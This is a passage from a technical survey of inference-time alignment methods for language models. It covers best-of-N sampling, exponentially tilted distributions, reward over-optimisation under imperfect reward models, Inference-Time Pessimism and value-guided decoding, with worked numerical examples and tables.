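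Yes-or-no rewards produce many ties. If best-of-N breaks ties at random and at least one draw succeeds, it returns a sample from the base policy conditioned on success, which is exactly π* for such a reward. In the three-letter problem with H = 10, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 264 draws. The resulting divergence from the base policy is 3.96, whereas the formula gives 4.58.

Beirami and colleagues also study the win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a new draw from the base model. Without ties it is N/(N + 1), because each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, and no reward function can make it higher. Best-of-16 wins at most 94 percent of the time. They compare best-of-N with drawing until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a base draw reaches the threshold with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, the divergence is log(1/p)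 and the win rate is 1 − p/2. Matching best-of-16's win rate this way takes 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but the divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84.

### Rank and size

The factor F(y)^{N−1} equals exp((N − 1) · log F(y)), so best-of-N is an exponential tilt with reward log F(y) instead of r(y) and temperature 1/(N − 1). Cubing every reward would change the tilted distribution π* but not best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the rewards.

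A three-response example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilted distribution that has the same divergence from the base policy, 0.42 nats.

| Response | Reward | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted, β = 0.336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
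| Middle | 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Best | 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Expected reward | | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.318 |

The middle response is barely better than the worst, but best-of-4 returns it half the time because it outranks three quarters of the draws. The tilted distribution diverges from the base model mainly by making the response with the large reward more likely. As a result, best-of-4 achieves only about two thirds of the possible gain.

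The reward gap also gives the distance between the two distributions. If π and π* are equally far from the base policy, the penalties in J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*) cancel and

KL(π ‖ π*) = (E_{π*}[r] − E_π[r])/β.

In the example this is (0.318 − 0.239)/0.336, or 0.24 nats. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding upper bound for any policy that diverges from the base no more than π* does. Such a policy must therefore be close to π* if it almost matches the reward of π*, provided that β is not too small.

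Balasundaram and Rameshwar identify the continuous rewards for which best-of-N and the tilted distribution agree exactly. There must be a highest reward b such that

P(r(y) ≤ t) = exp((t − b)/(β(N − 1))) for t ≤ b,

where y comes from the base policy. In other words, the shortfall b − r(y) has an exponential distribution with mean β(N − 1). They also study a discrete version, with d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the matching logarithmic formula. For N ≥ 4, the divergence KL(π_BoN ‖ π*) is approximately N/(8(N − 2)d²), so it vanishes quickly as the number of responses grows.

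Best-of-N can also come close to the tilted distribution for other reward distributions. If the reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, best-of-16 has an expected reward of 0.9412. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the base policy has an expected reward of 0.9413, and the KL divergence of best-of-16 from this tilted distribution is only 0.002 nats.

### Long responses

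Two theorems show that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution, in a limited sense, as responses get longer. Yang and colleagues assume that the base policy draws all H tokens independently from one distribution and that the reward is a sum of token rewards. They set the divergence budget to δH for some fixed δ, so that it grows with length, and set N = e^{δH}. The best of the N draws then has about the reward that the base policy reaches once in e^{δH} attempts. A large-deviation calculation, which finds how quickly the probability of an unusual average falls with length, shows that the tilted distribution with divergence δH has the same reward per token in the limit. Since best-of-N stays within the budget, the KL divergence between the two distributions must also be small per token.

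Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to a base policy in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, which excludes a proof checker or any other score that depends on the whole response. They prove that KL(π_BoN ‖ π*)/H goes to zero. The total divergence can still grow, but more slowly than H, so the theorem does not guarantee a small total variation distance between the two distributions over complete responses.

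The required N is also very large. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, it is 22,000 for 100 tokens and 5 · 10^21 for 500. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues derive a related limit for independent tokens with rewards between 0 and 1. The average reward of a long response is rarely far from its mean, so the number of draws needed for a fixed improvement grows exponentially with length. With 500 tokens and 10,000 draws, their bound gives less than a 1 percent chance of raising the average token reward by 0.12.

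### Soft best-of-N

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call the resampling policy π_N soft best-of-N. It picks one of its N draws, each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes its limits. With N fixed, it becomes best-of-N as β goes to zero and the base policy as β goes to infinity. With β fixed, it becomes π* as N goes to infinity.

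The convergence to π* follows from the output law. By symmetry among the draws,

π_N(y) = π_ref(y) · τ(y) · E[1/A_N(y)],

where A_N(y) is the average tilt in a sample made up of y and N − 1 fresh draws. The target has 1/Z in place of E[1/A_N(y)]. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, and the average of A_N(y) is τ(y)/N + (N − 1)Z/N. With w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y), this gives

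π*(y)/π_N(y) ≤ 1 + (w(y) − 1)/N.

Taking logarithms and averaging under π*, where w has mean 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref), gives the theorem:

KL(π* ‖ π_N) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)/N).

The proof assumes independent draws, an exact reward and a finite χ²-divergence. The reward need not be continuous. For a fixed β, the error is therefore at most of order 1/N. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N, however the rewards are distributed. Keeping this bound below 0.1 takes 14 draws at β = 0.5, about 55,000 at β = 0.1 and about 7 · 10^43 at β = 0.01.

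Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also bound the loss of reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward of π_N falls short of that of π* by at most a fraction M/(M + N), where M = e^{1/β}/Z − 1. Sampling 9M responses therefore keeps the loss to at most 10 percent.

The bound on KL can be quite loose. For example, if two equally likely responses have rewards 0 and 1 and β = 0.91, the tilt triples the odds of the better response, and π* returns it with probability 0.75. Soft best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.694 and soft best-of-8 with probability 0.724. From N = 4 to N = 8, the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_N) falls from 0.0077 to 0.0017, while the bound falls only from 0.061 to 0.031. The paper uses a two-response problem of this kind to argue that the 1/N rate is the best possible, but here the divergence falls roughly as 1/N².

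### The limit on reward gain

A developer comparing alignment methods may want to know how much reward any method could gain for a given divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression for the gain of the tilted distribution. It starts from the formula r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, averaged first under π* and then under π_ref:

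E_{π*}[r] = β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + β log Z,

E_{π_ref}[r] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β log Z.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E_{π*}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] = β · (KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)).

The sum of the two divergences is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the two-response example, the probability of the better response rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the gain is 0.25. The divergences are 0.131 and 0.144, and 0.91 times their sum is also 0.25. Since π* has the highest reward of any policy with the same or smaller divergence from the base, varying β gives the best possible reward for each KL budget.

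Earlier work found that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The identity gives the same relationship when the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the base policy. The two divergences are then equal, and the gain is σ · √(2 · KL(π* ‖ π_ref)). At 1.84 nats this is 1.92σ. The expected maximum of 16 normal draws is 1.77σ above the mean, so best-of-16 achieves 92 percent of the limit, but it is still 0.29 nats from π*. Tilting shifts the rewards upward without changing their spread, while best-of-16 also narrows the spread to just over half its original width.

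### Estimating the limit and testing methods against it

The identity contains π*, which a developer usually cannot sample from. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as the covariance, under the base policy, between r(y) and τ(y)/Z. With n draws from the base policy, they estimate the gain as the average reward under the self-normalised weights λ_i minus the unweighted average. Their estimate of KL(π* ‖ π_ref) uses the same draws and is algebraically identical to D̂_n, which Phan and colleagues analyse. Both estimates have errors of order 1/√n under mild conditions. In the experiments, the gain estimate usually settled with fewer than 1,000 draws per prompt, though small values of β needed more.

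They tested two tasks. For summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model condensed Reddit posts. For safety, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr answered prompts designed to elicit harmful text. They compared best-of-N, with N from 1 to 10,000, against three ways of training the model:

- PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm
- GRPO, the method that reduced the diversity of the theorem prover
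- DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model

Best-of-N was on or near the estimated limit at every divergence. The three training methods were well below it at every budget tested, even though the comparison used the best run from an extensive search over training settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training may use too few samples per prompt or a poorly calibrated reward, but they do not establish the cause. DPO's result is less surprising, because its training does not use the reward by which the methods are compared.

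The evidence for best-of-N is weakest at large divergences. The limit was estimated from 10,000 draws per prompt, so the estimated divergence cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. As β shrinks, the estimated reward approaches the reward of the best draw, which it cannot exceed. Best-of-10,000 also returns the best draw, so some of the agreement at large divergences results from the estimation method. The divergence of best-of-N is also an estimate, from a formula that Beirami and colleagues tested numerically but did not prove to be an upper bound on average.

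A policy can also come close to the highest win rate possible at its divergence without sampling from π*. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses, ordered from worst to best, that have base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 returns the best response 34 percent of the time. The distribution with the highest win rate at the same divergence returns it 41 percent of the time, but its win rate is only slightly higher, at 72.4 percent compared with 71.7 percent for best-of-4.

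In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reaching the high-divergence end of the curve also took nearly 10,000 generations and as many reward evaluations per prompt, which they consider impractical for deployment.

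## What can be recovered when the reward is only an estimate?

Drawing more responses never lowers the expected true reward of best-of-N when the reward is exact, but it can when the reward is estimated. Each extra draw is another chance to find a response that scores well by mistake, and best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response even if its score is wrong. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

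In the setting that Huang and colleagues study, the true reward r lies between 0 and R_max, but the algorithm never sees it. It sees only a reward model r̂, whose mean squared error under the base policy is

ε_RM² = E_{π_ref}[(r̂(y) − r(y))²].

Because ε_RM averages the error over the base policy's responses, it can be small even when r̂ is far off on a rare response. If r̂ overrates by 1 a response that the base policy produces once in 10,000 samples, and is exact on all others, ε_RM is only 0.01. The aim is a small regret J(π_c) − J(π) against a comparator policy π_c, where J(π) = E_π[r].

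The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how the error grows when a policy π moves away from the base:

E_π[|r̂ − r|] = E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r|] ≤ √(C_avg(π) · ε_RM²).

A policy with average coverage 100 can therefore have an average error up to ten times ε_RM. Most of the results below follow from this inequality.

### A limit that no computation removes

Suppose the base policy samples uniformly from 100 responses and the reward model scores them all 0. One response has true reward 1 and the rest have true reward 0. The reward model's mean squared error is 1/100, so ε_RM is 0.1. A comparator that always returns the good response has C_avg = 100, which makes √(C_avg · ε_RM²) equal to 1. Drawing and scoring every response a million times would not reveal which one is good. Any algorithm must give some response a probability of at most 0.01, and if that response is the good one, the regret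 is at least 0.99.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version for every base policy. Take any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest average coverage that a policy can have. Then there are a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε_RM and a comparator with C_avg(π_c) ≤ C for which

J(π_c) − J(π) ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε_RM²).

Their proof also sets r̂ to zero everywhere, so the algorithm's output distribution π cannot depend on the true reward. They then choose r to be as unfavourable to π as the error budget allows, by making it proportional to (π_c − π)/π_ref. The regret becomes

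ε_RM · √(Σ_y (π_c(y) − π(y))²/π_ref(y)).

If C_avg(π) is above C/8, the algorithm has relied too much on the scores and moved far from the base policy. The comparator is then the base policy, and the sum is C_avg(π) − 1, which is at least C/16. Otherwise, the algorithm has moved too little from the base policy. The comparator is then a policy with coverage between C/2 and C, and the sum is at least C/8. The rewards in this proof can be negative or exceed R_max, but the example with 100 responses reaches the same limit with rewards of 0 and 1.

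### Two opposing terms in best-of-N

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the regret is at most

R_max · C_avg(π_c) · log(R_max/ε_RM)/N + √(N · ε_RM²),

provided that N is at least a constant times C_avg(π_c) · log(R_max/ε_RM).

The first term covers the risk of drawing too few good responses. Its derivation compares best-of-N with truncated rejection sampling, which would use the same N draws to approximate π_c. Block and Polyanskiy's analysis bounds how far this approximation falls short of π_c. Best-of-N does at least as well as rejection sampling under r̂, because it picks the draw with the highest r̂.

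The second term accounts for over-optimisation. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the base policy does, so its average coverage is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its scores overstate the true reward by at most √N · ε_RM on average.

The second term is not an artefact of the proof. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with three responses in which the regret really grows in this way. The following version has ε_RM = 0.01:

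| Response | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8998 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Overrated | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 1 |

Best-of-5 has a regret of 0.59 relative to always returning the good response, because it often draws only ordinary responses. The regret falls to 0.01 at N = 50, then rises to 0.20 at N = 2,500 and 0.50 at N = 25,000, where the draws almost certainly include the overrated response. In the general construction, the overrated response has base probability 1/(2N) and a score that is too high by √N · ε_RM. The error can be this large because the same ε_RM permits larger errors on rarer responses.

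### When best-of-N has the wrong rate

Balancing the two terms gives N of about (R_max · C_avg/ε_RM)^{2/3} and a regret bound of about (R_max · C_avg · ε_RM²)^{1/3}, ignoring logarithms. This regret bound is proportional to ε_RM^{2/3}, while the lower bound for all algorithms is proportional to ε_RM. With R_max = 1, C_avg = 10 and ε_RM = 0.001, the best N is about 460 and the regret bound is about 0.022, while the square root in the lower bound is 0.0032.

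Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot avoid the slower rate in general. Their hard problem has responses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The base policy gives response i probability 3/4^i, and the comparator gives it about 1/2^i. The ratio between them doubles at each step until it reaches a cutoff, so C_seq is very large, but C_avg grows only with the logarithm of the cutoff. About 1/N of the comparator's probability lies on responses with ratios above N, which N draws from the base policy usually miss. If these responses carry the reward, any rule that returns one of its draws has a regret of about 1/N. Over-optimisation adds about √N · ε_RM, and the two terms are equal at N = ε_RM^{−2/3}. The theorem shows that no choice of N based only on C_avg and ε_RM is safe for all problems. It doesn't give a single problem on which every N fails, because the rewards in the construction depend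 on N.

Best-of-N avoids the slower rate if the comparator's largest probability ratio to the base policy, C_seq(π_c), is moderate. The first term in its bound then becomes R_max · exp(−N/C_seq(π_c)), which falls exponentially in N, so N only needs to be about C_seq(π_c) · log(R_max/ε_RM). The regret is then at most about √(C_seq(π_c) · ε_RM²), up to a logarithmic factor, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to ε_RM.

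When rewards are yes-or-no and the comparator is the base policy conditioned on a correct answer, C_seq and C_avg are equal, as in the three-letter example, and a well-chosen N gives a guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. For graded rewards and long responses, Huang and colleagues expect C_seq to be much larger than C_avg.

### Inference-Time Pessimism

In best-of-N, a larger N both improves the search and weakens the restraint on r̂. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in an algorithm called Inference-Time Pessimism. It aims for the policy that maximises

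E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

The χ² penalty suits this problem because C_avg is 1 + χ², and C_avg controls how much the scores can overstate the true reward. For any β > 0,

√(C_avg(π) · ε_RM²) ≤ (β/2) · C_avg(π) + ε_RM²/(2β).

The penalised score is therefore a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant. The algorithm is pessimistic because it maximises this lower bound instead of the unpenalised score.

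The maximiser is

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ get probability zero. Above λ, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas the usual tilt grows exponentially. The algorithm samples approximately from π_β in three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the λ̂ for which the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − λ̂)/β) over these draws is 1. The average falls steadily as λ̂ rises, so sorting the scores and checking the gaps between them finds the answer quickly.
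3. Draw responses again, accepting each with probability max(0, r̂(y) − λ̂)/(R_max − λ̂), and return the first one accepted. If N draws pass without an acceptance, return one further draw from the base policy.

For example, suppose four draws score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β = 0.1. Setting λ̂ = 0.5 gives weights 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. With R_max = 1, the third step has a 0.2 probability of accepting a response that scores 0.6 and a 0.6 probability of accepting one that scores 0.8.

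The guarantee for π_β takes only a few lines. Its true reward is at least its penalised score minus ε_RM²/(2β), up to the constant that all policies share. Its penalised score is at least that of the comparator, whose own score can be too low by at most √(C_avg(π_c) · ε_RM²). Together these give

J(π_c) − J(π_β) ≤ √(C_avg(π_c) · ε_RM²) + (β/2) · C_avg(π_c) + ε_RM²/(2β).

With β = ε_RM/√C_avg(π_c), the right side is 2 · √(C_avg(π_c) · ε_RM²), which is eight times the lower bound. Huang and colleagues show that estimating λ and stopping after N draws change the guarantee only by constant factors, as long as N is at least about R_max/β, up to logarithmic factors. This many draws is enough because no response has a ratio above R_max/β + 1.

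For a fixed β, extra draws only bring the output closer to π_β, so the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Performance can still decline with N if it starts out better than the guarantee, but it cannot fall below the guaranteed level. In the three-response problem, the recommended β is about 0.003. With this β, π_β returns the overrated response 0.34 percent of the time and has a regret of 0.0017, while the regret of best-of-N approaches 0.5 as N grows.

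The recommended β requires about R_max · √C_avg/ε_RM draws. For R_max = 1, C_avg = 10 and ε_RM = 0.001, this is about 3,200, compared with 460 for the best N in best-of-N. Some of the extra draws are unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that when N is below about 1/ε_RM, there is a problem with nearly constant C_avg on which every rule for choosing among the draws has a regret of at least about 1/N. Guaranteeing a regret of order ε_RM with such a rule therefore takes at least about 1/ε_RM draws. The guarantee is also hard to apply in practice because the right β depends on C_avg(π_c) and ε_RM, which a developer may not know.

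### Why exact sampling from the tilted distribution is not enough

Huang and colleagues state that the tilted distribution built from r̂, proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), can fail to meet this guarantee no matter how β is chosen. They take this result from their earlier work on training with a χ² penalty.

For example, suppose half of the base policy's responses are good, with true reward and score both 0.1. One in a million is bad, with true reward 0 but score 1. The rest have true reward and score both 0. Then ε_RM is 0.001, and a comparator that returns only good responses has C_avg = 2, so π_β is guaranteed a regret of at most 0.0028.

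The exponential tilt returns a good response only 52 percent of the time at β = 1, because it is so weak there, and returns the bad response 99 percent of the time at β = 0.05. Its regret is lowest near β = 0.09, where it is 0.027, still about ten times the guarantee. The χ² policy with its recommended β has a regret of 0.00013.

The difference comes from how fast the weights grow with the score. The bad response scores ten times as high as a good one, so its exponential weight is the tenth power of the good one's. A tilt that favours good responses over ordinary ones by 100 to 1 therefore favours the bad response over ordinary ones by 10^20 to 1, which is far more than enough to offset its low probability under the base policy. The χ² policy's weights grow linearly, so they favour the bad response over a good one by a factor of only about 640. That is too little to offset the base policy,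 which makes good responses 500,000 times as likely as the bad one.

Sampling the tilted distribution perfectly would not reduce this regret, because the distribution itself causes it. Best-of-20 uses only the order of the scores. Its regret here is about two millionths, even lower than the χ² policy's, because 20 draws almost never include the bad response.

Rejection sampling can also need far more draws for the exponential tilt than for the χ² policy. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the exponential tilt may need nearly 500 million draws, compared with about 20 for the χ² policy.

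### Experiments with imperfect reward models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per question from small open models and scored them with four reward models, from the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST to ArmoRM, which is based on Llama-3-8B. They drew 50 random subsets of the responses to each question to simulate repeated runs. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

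The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Mistral-7B. Best-of-N and Inference-Time Pessimism each had a budget of N = 8,192 samples.

| Benchmark and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | +10.3 | +46.2 | +129.6 | +91.4 |
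| MATH, best-of-N | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | +1.3 | +14.6 | +35.0 | +24.6 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −1.7 | +12.7 | +37.4 | +22.2 |

With the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-N made Mistral less accurate than a single draw on all three benchmarks, and pessimism prevented the loss. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did clearly better than pessimism on GSM8K. Across all four base models, pessimism had the higher average in 28 of 44 combinations, best-of-N in 15, and they tied in one. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, particularly on MMLU, where the standard errors for Mistral are 7 to 10 points.

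The comparison is also biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, which their theory predicts for yes-or-no rewards, where C_seq and C_avg can be equal. The experiments support the claim that pessimism is more stable at large N, but they do not test the graded rewards for which the theory predicts pessimism's main advantage. A trial with graded comparisons on 128 AlpacaEval questions was too noisy to separate the methods.

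The scores also explain why ArmoRM allowed such large N. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, it gave its highest score to a correct response, so best-of-N would always answer correctly with enough draws. A bound based only on the mean squared error doesn't account for this, and pessimism can be needlessly cautious in such cases.

### Judging by win rate instead of average reward

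*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that average true reward is often the wrong measure, because reward models usually learn from comparisons, which identify the better of two responses but don't set a scale for the reward. The paper instead measures the win rate against a fresh draw from the base policy. It replaces ε_RM with ε_pw, the average disagreement between r̂ and r about which of two draws from the base policy wins, counting a tie as half a win.

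Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has the smallest worst-case regret of any algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier lower bounds rely on a few rare responses with very high rewards. Such responses can change the average reward a great deal, but they barely change the win rate, because a response can do no better than win every comparison.

Over-optimisation remains a problem because the bound for best-of-N contains a term of about N · ε_pw, which grows with N. The paper's remedy is to draw N responses, keep the N/M with the highest scores and return one of them at random. With M = 50 and N = 5,000, this means picking at random from the top 100. As N grows, the result approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the base policy's responses, and the over-optimisation term stays at M · ε_pw. In the three-response problem with M = 50, the overrated response makes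 up 1 percent of that top group, so the regret in average reward settles at 0.005.

The paper also shows that, for any chosen factor, there are problems where the χ² policy's win-rate regret exceeds this simpler rule's by that factor, even with the best β. The two sets of results are compatible because they use different measures of both regret and reward error. A developer who cares about the size of rare failures has reason to prefer the average reward, but one who can only collect comparisons may have no meaningful average to use. Both remedies require choosing a parameter, β or M, based on how wrong the reward model is.

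One way to choose such a setting is to check the true reward on a small sample. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) used 200 labelled questions to tune how strongly the output should follow the base model and the reward model. They tested this on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B and an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. Each question had at most five possible answers, so they could sample the tilted distribution exactly.

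Following the reward alone gave exactly the reward's accuracy, while the base model alone scored 63.4 percent. The tuned combination of the two generally did better than either. When the reward was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, tuning made its weight negative, so a high reward counted against an answer. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues does not apply here, because the tuning uses the true reward.

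### When the reward must be learned from examples

The results so far take r̂ and its error as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when an algorithm can learn to choose good responses from labelled data alone. They assume that rewards are yes-or-no and that the true reward function belongs to a known class ℛ (the "realisability" assumption).

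The training data consist of m prompts, each with k responses from the base policy and a label showing whether each response is good. On a new prompt, the algorithm again gets k draws and must return a good one. The base policy must produce a good response with probability at least γ > 0 on essentially every prompt. The class ℛ is learnable if, for every γ and every target failure rate, some finite k and m are enough to achieve that rate with high probability. The same k and m must work for every true reward in ℛ, every distribution of prompts and every base policy that meets the γ condition.

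The answer depends on a number called the alignment dimension. Take d triples, each containing a prompt and two responses to it. There are 2^d ways to label one response in each triple as good. The class ℛ shatters the triples if, for each labeling, it contains a reward function that gives 1 to all the good responses and 0 to the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which ℛ shatters some set of d triples, and it is infinite if there is no largest d. By the theorem, ℛ is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

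A class with dimension 0 shows how this differs from learning the reward itself. There are infinitely many prompts, each with the same two responses, A and B. Under every reward function in the class, A is good on every prompt, but B may be good or bad on each prompt independently. The reward is not learnable because no finite sample can determine whether B is good on a new prompt. Choosing a good response still needs no training data. The algorithm returns A if it appears among the draws and B otherwise. Since the base policy must produce a good response, B is very likely to be good if A is absent.

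The dimension is infinite if ℛ contains every yes-or-no reward function on the same prompts and responses. Either response can be the only good one on any prompt, independently of other prompts, so ℛ shatters arbitrarily large sets. Labels on old prompts give no information about new ones, so when both responses appear among the draws for a new prompt, the algorithm can only guess which one is good.

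For finite dimension d, Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to compare responses instead of scoring them. It trains a predictor on pairs in which one response is good and the other bad. On a new prompt, it compares every pair of draws and returns the response with the most wins. If the predictor judges every mixed pair correctly, each good response beats all of the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones. A good response therefore has the most wins. For a failure rate η, it is enough to have

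k ≥ (1/γ) · log(2/η) and m of about (k²/η) · (d + log(1/δ)),

up to constants and logarithms, where δ is the chance that training goes wrong. With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, k is 37.

The converse holds because m training prompts come with at most mk responses. If ℛ shatters at least 4mk² triples, k new draws will probably all come from triples absent from the training data. The algorithm then has no better than an even chance of returning a good response. If the dimension is infinite, ℛ shatters a set of this size for every m and k.

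Hanneke and colleagues also show that learning a yes-or-no reward first and then selecting by it can fail even when the dimension is 0. In their example, each prompt has numbered responses, which are good up to an unknown cutoff, and the cutoff varies by prompt. A yes-or-no reward fixed in advance cannot match the cutoff on new prompts. An algorithm that compares the sampled responses can return the lowest-numbered one, which is good whenever any of them is. A graded score that falls as the number rises would also work. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning graded scores is enough in general.

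One pessimistic rule accepts a response only if every reward function consistent with the data accepts it, but this rule can fail too. In a variant of the A and B example, the two responses swap roles on one unknown prompt, which raises the dimension to 1. On a new prompt, neither response is certain to be good, so the rule rejects both. The χ² penalty is a different kind of pessimism because it lowers a response's weight without requiring certainty.

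The theorem does not yet cover preference data, the kind developers most often collect, in which a person says which of two responses is better. The algorithm can't tell from a preference alone whether both responses are bad, as it can from yes-or-no labels. Hanneke and colleagues leave preferences that come from graded rewards as an open problem, partly because it is unclear what should replace γ as a measure of the base policy's quality.

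## Why would scores for partial responses help, and what do they cost to learn?

Rejection sampling, best-of-N and Inference-Time Pessimism all wait for a complete response before scoring it. If a response goes wrong at its third token, the algorithm still pays for the hundreds that follow. A score for unfinished responses lets it reject the third token at once. Write y_{1:h} for the first h steps of a response. The ideal score is the true value function,

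V*(y_{1:h}) = E_{π_ref}[τ(y) | y_{1:h}],

which is the average tilt of the finished response when the base policy completes the prefix y_{1:h}. Before the first step V* equals Z, and for a finished response it equals τ(y).

### From values to next-token probabilities

The probability of a prefix under the tilted distribution is the total probability of its completions. Summing over all responses y that begin with y_{1:h} gives

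π*(y_{1:h}) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · τ(y)/Z = π_ref(y_{1:h}) · V*(y_{1:h})/Z.

Dividing this by the same formula for the prefix one step shorter cancels Z:

π*(y_h | y_{1:h−1}) = π_ref(y_h | y_{1:h−1}) · V*(y_{1:h})/V*(y_{1:h−1}).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the next-token probabilities of π* are proportional to π_ref times V*. V* is an average over completions, unlike the usual optimal value function in reinforcement learning, which takes the best completion and would therefore rate a prefix highly for one excellent ending that the base policy almost never produces.

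Rohatgi and colleagues call the resulting sampler action-level rejection sampling. It works one position at a time, accepting a candidate y_h with probability V*(y_{1:h})/(C_act · V*(y_{1:h−1})). If it rejects the candidate, it redraws only y_h.

The target multiplies the probability of a step by the ratio V*(y_{1:h})/V*(y_{1:h−1}), and C_act is the largest value of this ratio. Each step therefore takes C_act draws on average, so a whole response of H steps takes C_act · H. Rejection sampling on complete responses instead takes C_seq draws of H steps each.

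In the three-letter problem, V* is (2/3)^{H−h} for a prefix of length h without c, and 0 for a prefix with c. Adding a or b to a prefix without c multiplies the value by 3/2, and adding c lowers it to zero. C_act is therefore 1.5. For H = 100, the sampler draws about 150 letters, while sampling whole strings takes C_seq = 1.5^100 attempts.

Partial scores give this saving only if they carry information about the finished response. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves a lower bound for algorithms that query such scores and return only responses they have drawn. If the only guarantee is that the score changes by at most a factor L > 1 per step, getting within total variation distance 1/3 of the target takes on the order of L^{2H/3} operations in the worst case. In the proof, most of the target's probability lies in one of exponentially many branches,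 and each query rules out only a few.

### Reweighting without looking ahead

One substitute for V* that takes little compute is to check only the text so far. Locally constrained decoding, a standard method for generating text that must obey a rule, excludes any token that would immediately break the rule and samples from the others in proportion to π_ref. In the three-letter problem this gives exactly π*, because the chance of success is the same after a as after b. Usually tokens differ in how hard they make it to finish the response without breaking the rule, and the method doesn't account for this.

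Rohatgi and colleagues asked a model with half a billion parameters for a one-sentence story without the letter e. The model alone followed the rule in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Locally constrained decoding produced a character who "wants to buy two hamburgars", because it allowed the start of "hamburgers" and then blocked the normal ending. Weighting by V* would have made that start less likely, since few of its natural continuations avoid an e.

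The same issue arises when the reward is the model's own probability. For α > 1, the power distribution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α.

The distribution proportional to π_ref(y)^α is a tilted distribution with reward log π_ref(y), temperature β = 1/(α − 1) and tilt π_ref(y)^{α−1}. It makes likely responses more likely and needs no external reward. Karan and Du (2025) proposed it as a target for reasoning problems in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They were motivated by evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model's probability on responses that were already likely.

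People often confuse the power distribution with low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results to sum to one. A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows the difference. Let z_h be the sum that rescales step h. Low-temperature sampling returns y with probability

π_ref(y)^α/(z_1 · z_2 · … · z_H),

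whereas the power distribution divides π_ref(y)^α by one constant. The two agree only if the product of the z_h is the same for every response, and in general it isn't, because each z_h depends on the prefix.

Karan and Du give an example with strings of two letters and α = 2. The table uses their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

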